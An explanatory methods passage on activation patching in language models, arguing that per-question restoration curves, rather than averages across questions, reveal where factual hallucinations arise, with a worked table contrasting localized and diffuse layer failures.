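Averaging over questions can turn many sharp peaks into a flat curve. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) uses internal patterns to sort factual errors into two kinds: early layers fail to gather enough information about the subject, or later layers fail to select the right fact. Patching at the subject should mainly help with the early failures, so an average over both kinds would understate how well the patch works on early failures.

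The strongest layer for a single fact can change with the wording of the prompt. When *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower with three wordings, the strongest layers were 16, 12 and 20. The best layer for an edit also varies between facts. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), the layer where an edit made in English best matched the change needed in Hindi ranged from 4 to 24, and the most common layer was best for only 27 of 82 facts.

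Researchers should therefore start with a separate curve for each question. For example, a model with 24 layers might have two sets of failures. In the mixed set, each question has one faulty layer, and copying that layer's output gives a restoration score of 0.9. The faulty layers are spread evenly across the network. In the diffuse set, every layer contributes equally to every failure. The table shows what happens as the patch grows, assuming that the effects of different layers add up.

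| Layer outputs copied | Mixed set: fault at layer 5 | Mixed set: fault at layer 12 | Mixed set: fault at layer 20 | Mixed set: average | Diffuse set: every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1–8 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1–16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1–24 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The two sets have identical averages at every width, but a question's score in the mixed set jumps when the patch reaches its faulty layer, while all scores in the diffuse set rise gradually together. Publishing the spread of scores is a good start, since an average near 0 can result from large effects in opposite directions. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, the standard deviation was about 1, roughly the distance between no recovery and full recovery.

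Researchers can then cluster the curves to group questions whose answers return at similar layers and positions. Clustering algorithms find groups even in noise, so the groups should reappear when the same questions are reworded, and they should predict something that wasn't used to form them. The 2024 study of factual errors checked its two kinds of error in this way. When the model selected the wrong fact, the subject was often much more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. When the model failed to gather enough information about the subject, both associations were often weak and the model was less certain.

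Growing patches should copy what each layer adds, because a whole residual state already includes the contributions of all earlier layers. Layers' effects don't simply add up, so a sudden jump in the patch's effect might mean that it has reached a faulty layer or that it has completed a group of layers that only work together. Copying the newly added layer on its own can distinguish these cases. If that layer alone restores the answer, the loss is localized, and if only the group does, the loss is spread over the group.

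Very wide patches restore nearly all lost answers regardless of the cause, so the smallest width that restores an answer is more informative than whether any width does. Patches of the same width from unrelated questions show how much of the repair comes from width alone.
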